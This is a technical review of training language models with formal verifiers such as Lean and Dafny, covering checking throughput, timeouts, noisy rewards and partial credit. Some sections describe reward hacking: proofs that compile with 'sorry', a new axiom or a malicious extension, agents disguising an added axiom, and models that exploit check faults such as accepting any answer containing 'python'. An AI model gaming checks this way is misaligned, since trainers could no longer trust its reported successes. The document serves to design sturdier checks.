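| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| Lean started afresh | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |

Keeping Mathlib loaded doubled the throughput. Isolation, which prevents interference between rollouts, added 0.3 seconds to the median time but reduced throughput by only 2%. All three systems accepted the same 4,708 proofs, rejected the same 287 and timed out on the same five, so the shared processes in Kimina Lean Server caused no errors in this test. The proofs came from a public collection of mostly correct solutions, so the test shows little about what happens when a model submits files that disrupt the checker.

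Xin and colleagues also varied the number of proofs that AXLE handled at once on the same machine. Throughput rose from 0.29 proofs per second with one proof to 1.11 with four and 2.09 with eight. With 16, throughput stayed at 2.09, while the median time rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. All eight cores were already busy, so more requests only competed for them. Extra cores would have helped AXLE in this test, but the EPFL system, whose throughput barely grew even between 32 and 64 workers, first needed a way to keep its existing workers busy.

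### Why the median is a poor guide

Scoring 1,024 proofs in 30 seconds requires 34.1 verdicts per second. Each AXLE machine returns 2.09 per second, so this would take 17 machines with 136 cores in total.

This estimate already accounts for moderately slow proofs because it uses throughput instead of the median. Eight workers returning 2.09 verdicts per second spend an average of 3.8 seconds on each proof, nearly four times the 1.05-second median. An estimate based on the median would give only five machines, which is far too few.

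But the estimate ignores the second term of the bound. Five of the 5,000 checks ran for the full 150 seconds. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 proofs would contain one that runs this long on average, and about 64% of batches would contain at least one. Those batches would need at least 150 seconds, five times the target, even if every proof had its own core. With that many cores, each would be busy less than 3% of the time on average.

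A 30-second limit would remove the 150-second wait, but it wouldn't guarantee the target. With 17 machines, the ordinary work alone takes about 29 seconds. If a slow proof starts near the end, scoring could take almost a minute. Starting the slowest proofs first would avoid this, but the system usually can't identify them in advance.

Timeouts were much more common in the EPFL training run, at a rate of 3.5%. A batch at that rate contains about 36 timeouts, so practically every batch takes at least the full 60 seconds.

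These differences help to reconcile the EPFL result with a claim in *AXLE* that a typical verification takes "well under a second". That claim is somewhat optimistic even for the median, which was 1.05 seconds on the public proofs and 0.97 seconds in a second test on requests from AXLE's users. More importantly, a trainer has to wait for the whole batch, so the slowest checks could delay every step by a minute even if the median were half a second.

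Differences in the proofs and in scheduling matter too. In training, the EPFL system returned about 2.4 verdicts per second from 64 workers, and AXLE returned almost as many from eight. But when Milikic and colleagues compared their system with Kimina Lean Server on 10,000 existing proofs, using 64 workers for each, theirs took 0.179 seconds of elapsed time per proof and Kimina took 0.164. At that speed, 1,024 proofs would take about three minutes, so an inefficient Lean setup doesn't fully explain the seven minutes in training. The model's rollouts may have been harder to check, and the slow ones may have been unevenly distributed among the workers.

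Speeds measured on one system are also a poor guide to speeds on another. Dos Santos and colleagues reported 0.051 seconds per proof for Kimina on 64 cores. Milikic and colleagues tested the same server with the same number of workers on proofs from the same collection and measured more than three times as long per proof, though they used different processors and allowed a second attempt after each timeout. To estimate how long scoring will take, a trainer needs to time a sample of the model's own rollouts on the machines that will check them.

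### The price of a stricter check

The fastest way to check a Lean file is to compile it, but a file can compile without proving the intended theorem. The file may contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing argument. It may introduce the conclusion as a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Or it may prove an easier statement under the original name. If training rewarded any file that compiled, a model could learn to write such files instead of proving the intended theorems.

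AXLE's `verify_proof` tool compares the submission with a separate file that contains the intended theorem. It rejects submissions with missing arguments, changed statements, axioms outside a short approved list, or certain operations that bypass Lean's safety rules. The EPFL system similarly searched each file for forbidden constructs and compared the proved statement with the original.

`verify_proof` is still reliable only if everything in the finished file passed through Lean's kernel. Lean lets users write programs that extend the language, and a malicious program could insert a result that the kernel never checked. SafeVerify and Comparator guard against this by rechecking the file's contents with the kernel. They also add protections such as isolating the submission from the checker.

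Xin and colleagues ran the three tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, four at a time, with a 600-second limit per request. The mean times below are calculated from the reported throughput. The last column uses those means to estimate the time for 1,024 proofs on 64 workers, assuming the work divides evenly and each worker runs at the same speed.

| Tool | Median | Approximate mean | Verdict within 600 s | 1,024 proofs on 64 workers |
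|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 9 s | 100% | 2.5 min |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37 s | 99.9% | 10 min |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 154 s | 93.8% | 41 min |

With generation and updates as fast as in the EPFL run, Comparator would take up about 80% of each step. Such a delay matters much less for a single final check. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that Comparator took 155 seconds to certify ten theorems from a Lean project with 22 files and 7,384 lines.

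The additional strictness changed no verdicts in the comparison with Comparator, which agreed with `verify_proof` on all 938 requests it finished. SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on seven of 999 requests, each time rejecting a valid proof because of how Lean names private helper theorems. These would be false negatives if SafeVerify's verdict were used as the reward.

This is good evidence that ordinary submissions rarely exploit the weaker check, but weaker evidence that exploits would stay rare in reinforcement learning, where an update makes any accepted exploit more likely. Xin and colleagues recommend adding a strict checker when submissions come from untrusted sources, and they give a constructed example that `verify_proof` accepts but a second run through the kernel would reject. They also cite a benchmark in which coding agents disguised an added axiom, though `verify_proof`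 catches that trick.

A trainer could save time by running a fast check on every proof and Comparator only on those that pass. In the sample from AXLE's users, Comparator accepted 58 of the 938 proofs it finished, so this would avoid most of the slow checks. It would help less in a run like EPFL's, where about 64% of the rollouts with a Lean verdict were valid. The trainer could also run Comparator on a random sample of accepted proofs after each update. Training wouldn't have to wait for the results, but the trainer would discover an exploit only after rewarding it.

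### Using far more processors

GPU machines usually have a fixed number of CPU cores, which may be too few for verification, so larger projects run Lean on separate machines. According to Milikic and colleagues, the Kimina-Prover developers used 640 cores for verification during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used thousands to run Lean during proof search. The EPFL team's 64 workers were the most it could readily get on a shared university cluster.

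The EPFL workers did at most 26,880 worker-seconds of work, the total if all of them had been busy for 420 seconds. Many were idle, so the actual figure was lower. Divided evenly across 640 cores, the work would take at most 42 seconds, so the 60-second limit would determine the minimum scoring time. The step could then take as little as 690 seconds, and scoring would be 9% of that. Reaching that figure would require a scheduler that starts the slowest proofs early and doesn't retry them.

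*Running Lean at Scale* describes a larger service built by Harmonic, the company that developed the theorem-proving system *Aristotle* (2025). The service runs on preemptible cloud machines, which are cheap because the provider may reclaim them at any time. An early version tied each connection to one machine, so some machines became overloaded while others were mostly idle, and a client that lost its connection had trouble resuming its work.

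Harmonic then built a central router with one queue for all requests. The router sends each request to any machine with an idle core and resends it to another if that machine disappears. Answers can return in any order, so a slow request doesn't hold up quick ones. Because Aristotle searches for proofs step by step, a request may continue from a half-finished proof. The service compresses the proof's state to about 8% of its original size and sends it with the request, so any machine can continue the proof.

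The service also adjusts its size to the queue. If it completed R requests in the last minute, has L waiting and wants to clear them within C minutes, it needs

number of machines = (R + L / C) / P

where P is the number of requests that one machine completes per minute. Suppose ten machines completed 6,000 requests in the last minute, or 600 each, and another 30,000 are waiting. To clear the queue in five minutes while new requests continue at the same rate, the service needs (6,000 + 6,000) / 600 = 20 machines.

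With this method, expanding from one unit of capacity to 100 took ten minutes instead of two hours. While Aristotle worked on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the service ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors and kept 95–100% of them in use. Lean can therefore run on hundreds of thousands of processors with few of them idle, at least when there is a steady supply of short tasks.

When training runs in separate phases, no checks arrive during most of the step, then a thousand or more arrive together. Scoring in the EPFL run took seven minutes, which is less time than Harmonic's service takes to expand a hundredfold. The trainer would have to keep the machines running between batches, share them with other projects or spread the checks over the whole step. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with a separate reward service designed around a constraint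 on the whole batch.

### Checking while the model generates

Lean runs on CPUs and generation runs on GPUs, so both can run at the same time. The simplest approach is to check each proof as soon as the model finishes writing it. Verdicts on much shorter rollouts could then be ready before the longest rollout ends. This wouldn't change the rewards. After generation, the trainer would wait only for the checks that were still running, although a proof that finished last and was slow to check could still delay it by up to a minute.

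The trainer can remove that delay as well by letting the model start the next batch before the current one has its scores. While Lean checks batch 1, the GPUs generate batch 2. Once the scores for batch 1 arrive, the trainer updates the model, and Lean starts on batch 2. With the EPFL times, the 420 seconds of checking could largely overlap with the other 630 seconds, so each step would take about 630 seconds instead of 1,050.

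The disadvantage is that the rewards are for proofs that an earlier version of the model wrote. By the time the trainer uses batch 2, it has already updated the model on batch 1, so the current model might no longer write the same proofs, or might write them with very different probabilities.

GRPO can partly correct for this. For each token, or piece of text, it divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated it. In the EPFL run, GRPO stopped raising the probability of a token from a successful proof once this ratio passed 1.2, and stopped lowering the probability of a token from a failed proof once the ratio fell below 0.8. These limits prevent very large changes based on old data. But as the data get older, more tokens may already be beyond the limits, so the model would learn less from them.

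The advantages can be outdated too. Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds and gets an advantage of 2.65. If the current model would now solve the same problem half the time, a fresh group would typically give each success an advantage of only 1.00. The ratio corrects for changes in token probabilities but doesn't recalculate the group's success rate.

A small delay is already normal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training made 16 updates on each set of outputs, so the last update used outputs from a model that was 15 updates old. The EPFL run made one update per batch, so generating one batch ahead would make its rollouts one update old. A delay of one update seems unlikely to do much harm when each update is small, but the EPFL experiments didn't test this because they never used a late verdict in a later update. In one version, the trainer cancelled late checks and used a learned model's predictions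 instead.

Another option is to update as soon as enough verdicts have arrived and leave the slow ones for later. This is awkward with GRPO, which needs every reward in a group to calculate any of the group's advantages. If 3.5% of checks time out independently, about a quarter of all groups of eight contain at least one timeout. Slow checks may instead cluster on the same problems, so that fewer groups have to wait. But the first updates would then favour problems that are quick to verify, and the model would learn from the slow ones later, using older rollouts.

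Overlapping also requires the checks to keep up with generation on average. At the mean time from the comparison above, Comparator would need about 41 minutes per batch on 64 workers, while generation and updates take about ten minutes. Unchecked batches would pile up, and their rewards would lag further behind with every step. Keeping up would take around 250 workers, even if the work were divided evenly.

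## What do timeouts and wrong verdicts do to training?

A time limit keeps one slow check from holding up a whole batch, but the trainer still has to assign a reward to any output whose check timed out or leave that output out of training. Usually the output gets a reward of 0, the same as an incorrect proof, so the time limit influences what the model learns.

### Four ways to treat a timeout

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem. Lean accepts two, rejects four and reaches the time limit on the other two. The trainer can score the timeouts as failures, give them a small penalty, drop them, or check them again with a longer limit. The table shows the advantages GRPO would assign under each option, assuming the longer check accepts one of the two and rejects the other.

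| Treatment of a timeout | Accepted proofs | Rejected proofs | Timed-out proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −0.02 | 1.73 | −0.56 | −0.61 |
| Drop from the group | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Check again | 1.29 | −0.77 | 1.29 if correct, −0.77 if not |

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) treats timeouts as failures. This is simple, and it discourages proofs that occupy the workers for a long time. But every correct proof that times out becomes a false negative, and the update makes that proof less likely. The model shifts toward proofs that Lean can check quickly.

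Milikic and colleagues use a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout in training. This makes almost no difference in the group above, but it can matter much more when Lean accepts none of the attempts. Suppose seven attempts are wrong and the only correct one times out. If timeouts score 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to training. If the trainer subtracts 0.02 before GRPO normalizes the rewards, the correct proof gets an advantage of −2.65 and each incorrect one gets 0.38. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the small penalty discourages the only correct proof as strongly as a large one would. Applying the penalty after normalization would avoid this.

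Dropping timeouts protects both correct and incorrect proofs from that push. In the example, an incorrect proof that Lean rejects quickly gets −0.71, while one whose check times out gets 0. Over many updates, this could favour outputs that are slow to check, and training would slow down as they became more common.

A similar choice is whether to leave an output out of the update when it reaches the length limit before the model has finished writing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in reward checks, reports that leaving these outputs out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

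Checking again is the only option that provides more information. Retrying with the same time limit helps only if the first attempt failed for a temporary reason, such as a busy machine. A longer limit can settle more cases but takes more time.

### How many timeouts hide correct proofs?

Milikic and colleagues checked 24,576 rollouts, the equivalent of 24 of their training batches, and 870 reached the 60-second limit. When they rechecked those 870 with a 600-second limit, Lean accepted 463, rejected 334 and left 73 unresolved.

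Of the 797 resolved timeouts, 58% were correct proofs, compared with 64% of the rollouts that received a verdict within 60 seconds. A timeout was therefore very weak evidence of whether a proof was correct. Depending on how many of the 73 unresolved cases were correct, between 53% and 62% of all timeouts were correct proofs, so scoring timeouts as failures was wrong most of the time.

The overall false-negative rate was still low. Lean had accepted about 15,000 proofs within the first minute, so the 463 late ones made up about 3% of the proofs known to be correct.

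Incorrect Lean proofs timed out slightly more often than correct ones, about 3.8% of the time. With Alive2, most of the optimizations that timed out were correct. The difference may be because a correct Lean proof already contains most of the argument, while an incorrect one may make a tactic search for a long time for something that doesn't exist.

Rechecking every timeout during training would lengthen most steps from about 17 minutes to about 27. An average batch contains about 36 timeouts, so 64 workers could recheck them all at once, but about three of the checks would run for the full 600 seconds. The trainer would gain about 19 correct proofs per step, in addition to the roughly 625 that Lean had already accepted. The checks could instead run in the background and supply rewards for a later update, but this would bring the problems with older rollouts described in the previous section.

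When the average loss is 3%, the loss on particular theorems can be larger. If every correct proof of a theorem needs a tactic that is too slow for the time limit, the model never receives a reward for proving it.

### Does a shorter limit help or hurt?

Milikic and colleagues trained the same model twice, with time limits of 60 and 13 seconds. They tested both versions on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems written as formal theorems, and allowed 180 seconds per check. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@32 is the percentage it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

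| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Trained with a 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Trained with a 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |

With the shorter, 13-second limit, pass@1 improved by 6.0 points instead of 8.6, about 30% less. Pass@32 fell in both runs, and fell further with the shorter limit. Rising pass@1 and falling pass@32 are common with GRPO, which tends to concentrate the model's attempts on solutions it already finds often. The shorter limit may have strengthened this effect by rewarding a narrower range of proofs.

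The researchers trained only one model at each limit. Pass@1 scores varied by about 0.6 points when they repeated the evaluation, but that doesn't include variation between training runs. They trained two models under one other condition, and those differed by 0.5 points in pass@1 and 0.3 in pass@32. The 2.6-point gap in pass@1 is therefore probably real. The 1.6-point gap in pass@32 is less certain, because repeated evaluations of those two models varied by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

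The comparison also gave both models the same number of problems, but the run with the shorter limit took about 34 hours and the other about 50. Another 16 hours of training for the shorter run might have closed the gap or reduced pass@32 further.

Kim and Yun compared time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and reached a more favourable conclusion about short limits. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often took longer, so the model received too few rewards. Limits of 10 to 30 seconds worked much better. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and in some tests 10 or 15 seconds gave better results than 30. They suggest that excluding very complex proofs encourages the model to write concise ones, which are less likely to contain errors and may generalize better.

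The evidence for this explanation is limited. Training with the 15-second limit improved the model's miniF2F score by only 1.2 points with 32 attempts and 2.5 points with 64. Repeated evaluations varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so small differences between the 10, 15 and 30-second limits could easily be noise.

But their reward system also slightly favored timeouts over rejected proofs when no attempt at a theorem succeeded. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error received −0.05, and each later one received −0.1. In a proof that timed out, every tactic received 0.

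The two studies seem to disagree, but their results are compatible. Both found that a limit can be too short, and neither tested the other's main comparison. Their models also wrote very different outputs:

| | Milikic and colleagues | Kim and Yun |
|---|---|---|
| Limits compared | 13 and 60 s | 5, 10, 15 and 30 s |
| Maximum output | 30,720 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Rollouts per theorem | 8 | 4 |
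| Attempts per problem in the evaluation | 1 and 32 | 32 and 64 |
| Limit that clearly reduced performance | 13 s | 5 s |

Kim and Yun's model wrote only Lean code, in at most 1,024 tokens, so a 15-second limit probably excluded few of its correct proofs. A 13-second limit could exclude many more when outputs are up to 30 times as long. Checking speeds also differ between systems, so a proof that passes within 13 seconds on one may time out on another.

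A more transferable way to choose a time limit is to check a sample of the model's own rollouts with a generous limit and measure what share of the correct ones can be checked within 10, 20 or 60 seconds. The trainer would need to repeat this as the model changes.

### Random errors mostly weaken the update

Cheaper checks can produce false positives as well as false negatives, and the effect of both is easiest to calculate when the errors are random. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the probability that the check accepts a correct output, and let the false-positive rate (FPR) be the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. If the true reward r* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, then

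expected observed reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r*

For a correct output, the right-hand side equals TPR. For an incorrect one, it equals FPR.

The basic policy gradient multiplies each output's reward by the direction that makes that output more likely, then averages over all outputs. The constant FPR has no effect on this average because it pushes every output up by the same amount, and these pushes cancel since the probabilities must add up to 1. The result is the gradient from a perfect check, multiplied by TPR − FPR.

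For Lean with a 60-second limit, the EPFL audit implies a true positive rate (TPR) of about 0.97. If false positives are negligible, the gradient keeps 97% of its strength. With a TPR of 0.85 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.12, it keeps 73%. The reward contains no information about correctness if the two rates are equal, and training makes the model worse if the FPR exceeds the TPR.

GRPO changes the result because it divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average difference in advantage between correct and incorrect outputs becomes

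(TPR − FPR) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of outputs that the check accepts. The sign still depends on TPR − FPR, but the strength of the update now also depends on q, and so on how difficult the problem is.

Suppose a check either rejects 40% of correct outputs or accepts 40% of incorrect ones. TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both cases, so the basic gradient would keep 60% of its strength. For GRPO with groups of eight, the average update compares with that of a perfect check as follows:

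| True success rate | 40% false negatives | 40% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 48% |
| 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 48% | 63% |

On hard problems, false positives weaken the update more than false negatives do. This matters for formal verification because early success rates are often low. Rad and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with a three-billion-parameter model that writes Python code. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

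Rad and colleagues also conclude that, in their model of GRPO, random errors affect only the speed of learning, as long as the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. With unlimited training, accuracy ends up the same as with perfect rewards. Their analysis assumes that the language model sometimes solves the problem before training, and it omits the penalty that many trainers add to keep a model close to its starting point.

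El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, include that penalty and prove that random errors then lower the final success rate. The size of the drop depends on the strength of the penalty. For a problem that the starting model solves 10% of the time, and a check with the rates of 0.85 and 0.12 used above, their formula gives a final success rate of 34% with a penalty coefficient of 1, compared with 45% for a perfect check. With a coefficient of 0.01, as in the EPFL runs, both checks give practically 100%. The formula assumes ideal optimization, so a real model could still lose more.

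### Experiments that find errors harmless

In some experiments, models have tolerated a large amount of random error in their rewards. In one by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, the trainer reversed every reward for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. When the trainer reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, correct and incorrect answers had the same average reward, and the model didn't learn.

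*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for programs scored with unit tests. When every reward was reversed in up to 15% of groups, the best validation score stayed within two points of the run with no reversed rewards. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

GRPO's normalization may explain part of this difference. If all eight attempts fail and the trainer reverses all eight rewards, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero. If it reverses only one, that incorrect attempt gets an advantage of 2.65.

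Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. Lv and colleagues found that a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. Part of these losses may come from their training setup, which did not limit how far each token's probability could move in an update. Restoring that limit in a short test improved accuracy by about six points.

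Results from Qwen models need particular caution because some of these models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have improved because it had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

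*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim that training is robust to errors. It argues that supposedly wrong answers in earlier experiments were often correct, and that random errors are a poor model of rule-based checks, which always give the same answer the same verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its results, when wrong reference answers were taken from the model's own mistakes, the average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

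These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Random errors push the model in no particular direction, so they partly cancel out over many updates. But a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so rewarding them pushes it in the same direction each time.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows both rates, it can reverse the formula for the expected reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

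The corrected reward equals the true reward on average. If the verifier accepts 85% of correct outputs and 12% of incorrect ones, an accepted output scores 1.21 and a rejected one scores −0.16. But GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction completely, so the trainer has to apply it after normalizing.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested two corrections for verifier errors with GRPO. One needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates, and becomes unstable when the true-positive and false-positive rates are close. The other needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second, smaller checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the improvement over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checks.

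A trainer could estimate the false-negative rate from timeouts in the same way, by rechecking a random sample with a longer time limit. This would correct the average loss of reward, but not the model's bias toward proofs that are quick to check. The second correction also failed in the experiments with the model's own wrong answers, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### Errors that a model can learn to produce

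The formula assumes that every incorrect output is equally likely to be accepted. Suppose a check has a TPR close to 1 but also accepts any output containing a certain word, which at first appears in 1% of incorrect outputs. If the check rejects all other incorrect outputs, the FPR is 0.01 and the formula predicts almost perfect learning. But outputs with that word always get the full reward, so training makes them more common. Once every output contains the word, both rates are 1 and the reward no longer depends on correctness.

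In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added various faults to an otherwise exact check.

| Fault in the check | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of marking formulas | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
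| Accepts answers that are nearly correct | Learning stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact check. With "Certainly", the model added the word and still did the arithmetic mostly correctly, but the reward no longer pushed it to improve. With "python", it started writing code and making up the output instead of doing the arithmetic step by step.

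The damage depended on how much extra reward an output earned by containing the word and how often the model used the word before training. The overall error rate at the start predicted the damage poorly, because collapse was possible even when that rate was very low. The models didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

Using the exact check occasionally gave limited protection. With the check on every tenth step, training was delayed but did not stall. Preventing collapse required the check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word.

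Timeouts are most like the check that rejects a common way of marking formulas. Both reject correct answers because of how the model wrote them, and the model can avoid this by writing them differently. The damage should therefore be small when a theorem also has a proof that is quick to check. If every proof takes too long to check within the time limit, the model can't learn to prove the theorem under that limit, however long it trains.

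False positives are rarer with a proof assistant but can still occur when the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were true for trivial reasons, so proving them showed nothing about the original problem. Others were impossible to prove, so any checks on them would be wasted.

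Models do not always exploit predictable false positives. The survey also describes a study of MBPP, a set of short Python problems with incomplete tests. These tests accepted 15.3% of an untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Training with the incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The gaps in the tests differed from problem to problem, so there may have been no single trick for the model to learn.

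### Rare successes make false positives more important

A check that looks accurate can still reward mostly incorrect outputs when correct ones are rare. Milikic and colleagues had three public models write proofs for ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and found that 9% were valid. Suppose a check accepts 85% of valid proofs and 12% of invalid ones, close to the rates they measured for a neural network trained to predict Lean's verdicts. Out of 1,000 proofs, the check would accept about 77 of the 90 valid ones and 109 of the 910 invalid ones, so only 41% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

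The general formula, where π is the share of valid outputs, is

share of accepted outputs that are valid = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With the same two rates, the result changes greatly with π:

| Valid outputs | Accepted outputs that are valid |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 9% | 41% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 64% | 93% |

The last row matches the share of valid proofs in the EPFL training run, so a check that works well there could mostly reward invalid proofs on a harder set of problems. For 90% of accepted proofs to be valid when only 9% of all proofs are, the FPR would have to fall from 12% to about 0.9%. The error rates may also change with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

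The problem is most obvious on theorems the model can't yet prove. Lean rejects all eight attempts, so the model doesn't change. A check with a 12% false positive rate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of them, and the update then makes an incorrect proof more likely.

Random false positives needn't prevent learning. In the ProofNet example, a valid proof is still seven times as likely to be accepted as an invalid one. With groups of eight, the average update is about 66% as strong as it would be with a perfect check. With an exact verifier whose time limit was so short that it lost half of all valid proofs, the figure would be about 53%. If all errors were random, the less accurate check would give the stronger signal. But 59% of the proofs it rewarded would be invalid, compared with none for the exact verifier. If many of these invalid proofs shared a feature, the model could learn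 to produce that feature.

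## What has training against a formal verifier achieved, and on which programs?

Three recent systems used a program verifier in the reward for training a language model, and in each, the verifier accepted a larger share of the model's outputs as a result. Ma and colleagues trained models to write verified programs for Dafny and for Nagini, a similar verifier for Python. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues) trained a model to optimize compiled code, using Alive2 to check each change. The programs were mostly short. None of the systems relied on a yes-or-no verdict alone.

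### Why a yes-or-no verdict gives little signal

Suppose a program has six proof obligations, and a model has a 50% chance of satisfying each one independently. On average, one attempt in 64 satisfies all six. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 88% chance that all eight fail. A pass-or-fail reward is then the same for every attempt, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. But the eight attempts almost always differ in how many obligations they satisfy, and Dafny's error messages identify which obligations failed.

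Ma and colleagues built their reward from these messages. They trained on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and set two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its loop invariants, assertions and other proof hints, and must supply them. In code generation, the model receives only the specification and must write both the code and the proof.

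A rollout in this system is an episode of up to 20 turns. In each turn, the model can verify its current program, run it on an input, check that the specification is unchanged, or submit an answer. It sees the result and can revise the program. The episode's reward depends on its best submission, so an unsuccessful early attempt doesn't lower the reward.

### Partial credit from proof obligations

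The reward sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. For each category c, let N_c be the number of obligations in the task and e_c the number of failures in the submission. The share satisfied is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and the obligation ratio is a weighted average over the categories that occur in the task:

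Ω = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c)

In annotation repair, loop invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5 and the other categories 0.25. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Ma and colleagues fix the counts N_c before the model writes anything so that it can't raise its score by adding trivially true invariants.

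A submission scores Ω, plus 2 if the program verifies honestly, minus 1 if it alters the specification, and minus 3 if it tells the verifier to assume something without proof. An honest partial attempt therefore scores between 0 and 1, and a complete proof scores up to 3. An episode with no submission scores −1.5.

One logged episode concerns a method that should return true if a key occurs exactly once in an array. The method counts occurrences as it goes through the array. The log doesn't give the values of N_c, but one postcondition and two invariant obligations reproduce all four scores:

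| Submission | What Dafny could not prove | Obligation ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The postcondition, and an invariant that the count never exceeds 1 | (1 × ½ + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | The postcondition | (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | An assertion that the count is right for the whole array | (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Nothing | 1 | 3 |

The first invariant was false because a key can occur more than once. The model replaced it with one that relates the count to the method's answer. In its last submission, the model added an assertion that the part of the array up to its full length is the whole array, and Dafny could then complete the proof.

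With a pass-or-fail reward, the first three submissions would have scored 0, but the episode would still have earned the full reward because its last submission verified. Partial credit changes the reward when an episode ends before the model completes a proof.

Suppose the eight episodes in a group have best scores of 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0. A pass-or-fail reward would make every advantage zero because none of the episodes verified, while partial credit gives advantages from 1.81 for the best episode to −1.29 for the two worst. If one of the two worst had instead verified and scored 3, its advantage would be 2.51, and the advantage of the episode that scored 1 would fall to 0.24. The large bonus therefore directs most of the update toward complete proofs as soon as the model finds one.

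### When partial credit favours the wrong program

The obligation ratio depends on which errors the verifier reports, so it can differ from how close a program is to being correct. In another logged episode, the task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program moved inward from both ends of the array, which works only on sorted arrays, but its obligation ratio was 1. The third program correctly compared every pair but lacked the necessary loop invariants, and its ratio was 0.67.

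The likely reason is that a verifier assumes a loop's invariants when it checks the code after the loop. The incorrect program declared invariants that closely matched the postconditions. Dafny reported these invariants as false but could still use them to prove the postconditions. In code generation, Ma and colleagues take the counts from the specification alone, so errors in the model's own invariants are not penalized. The correct program had no invariants to help prove the postconditions, so its errors were counted.

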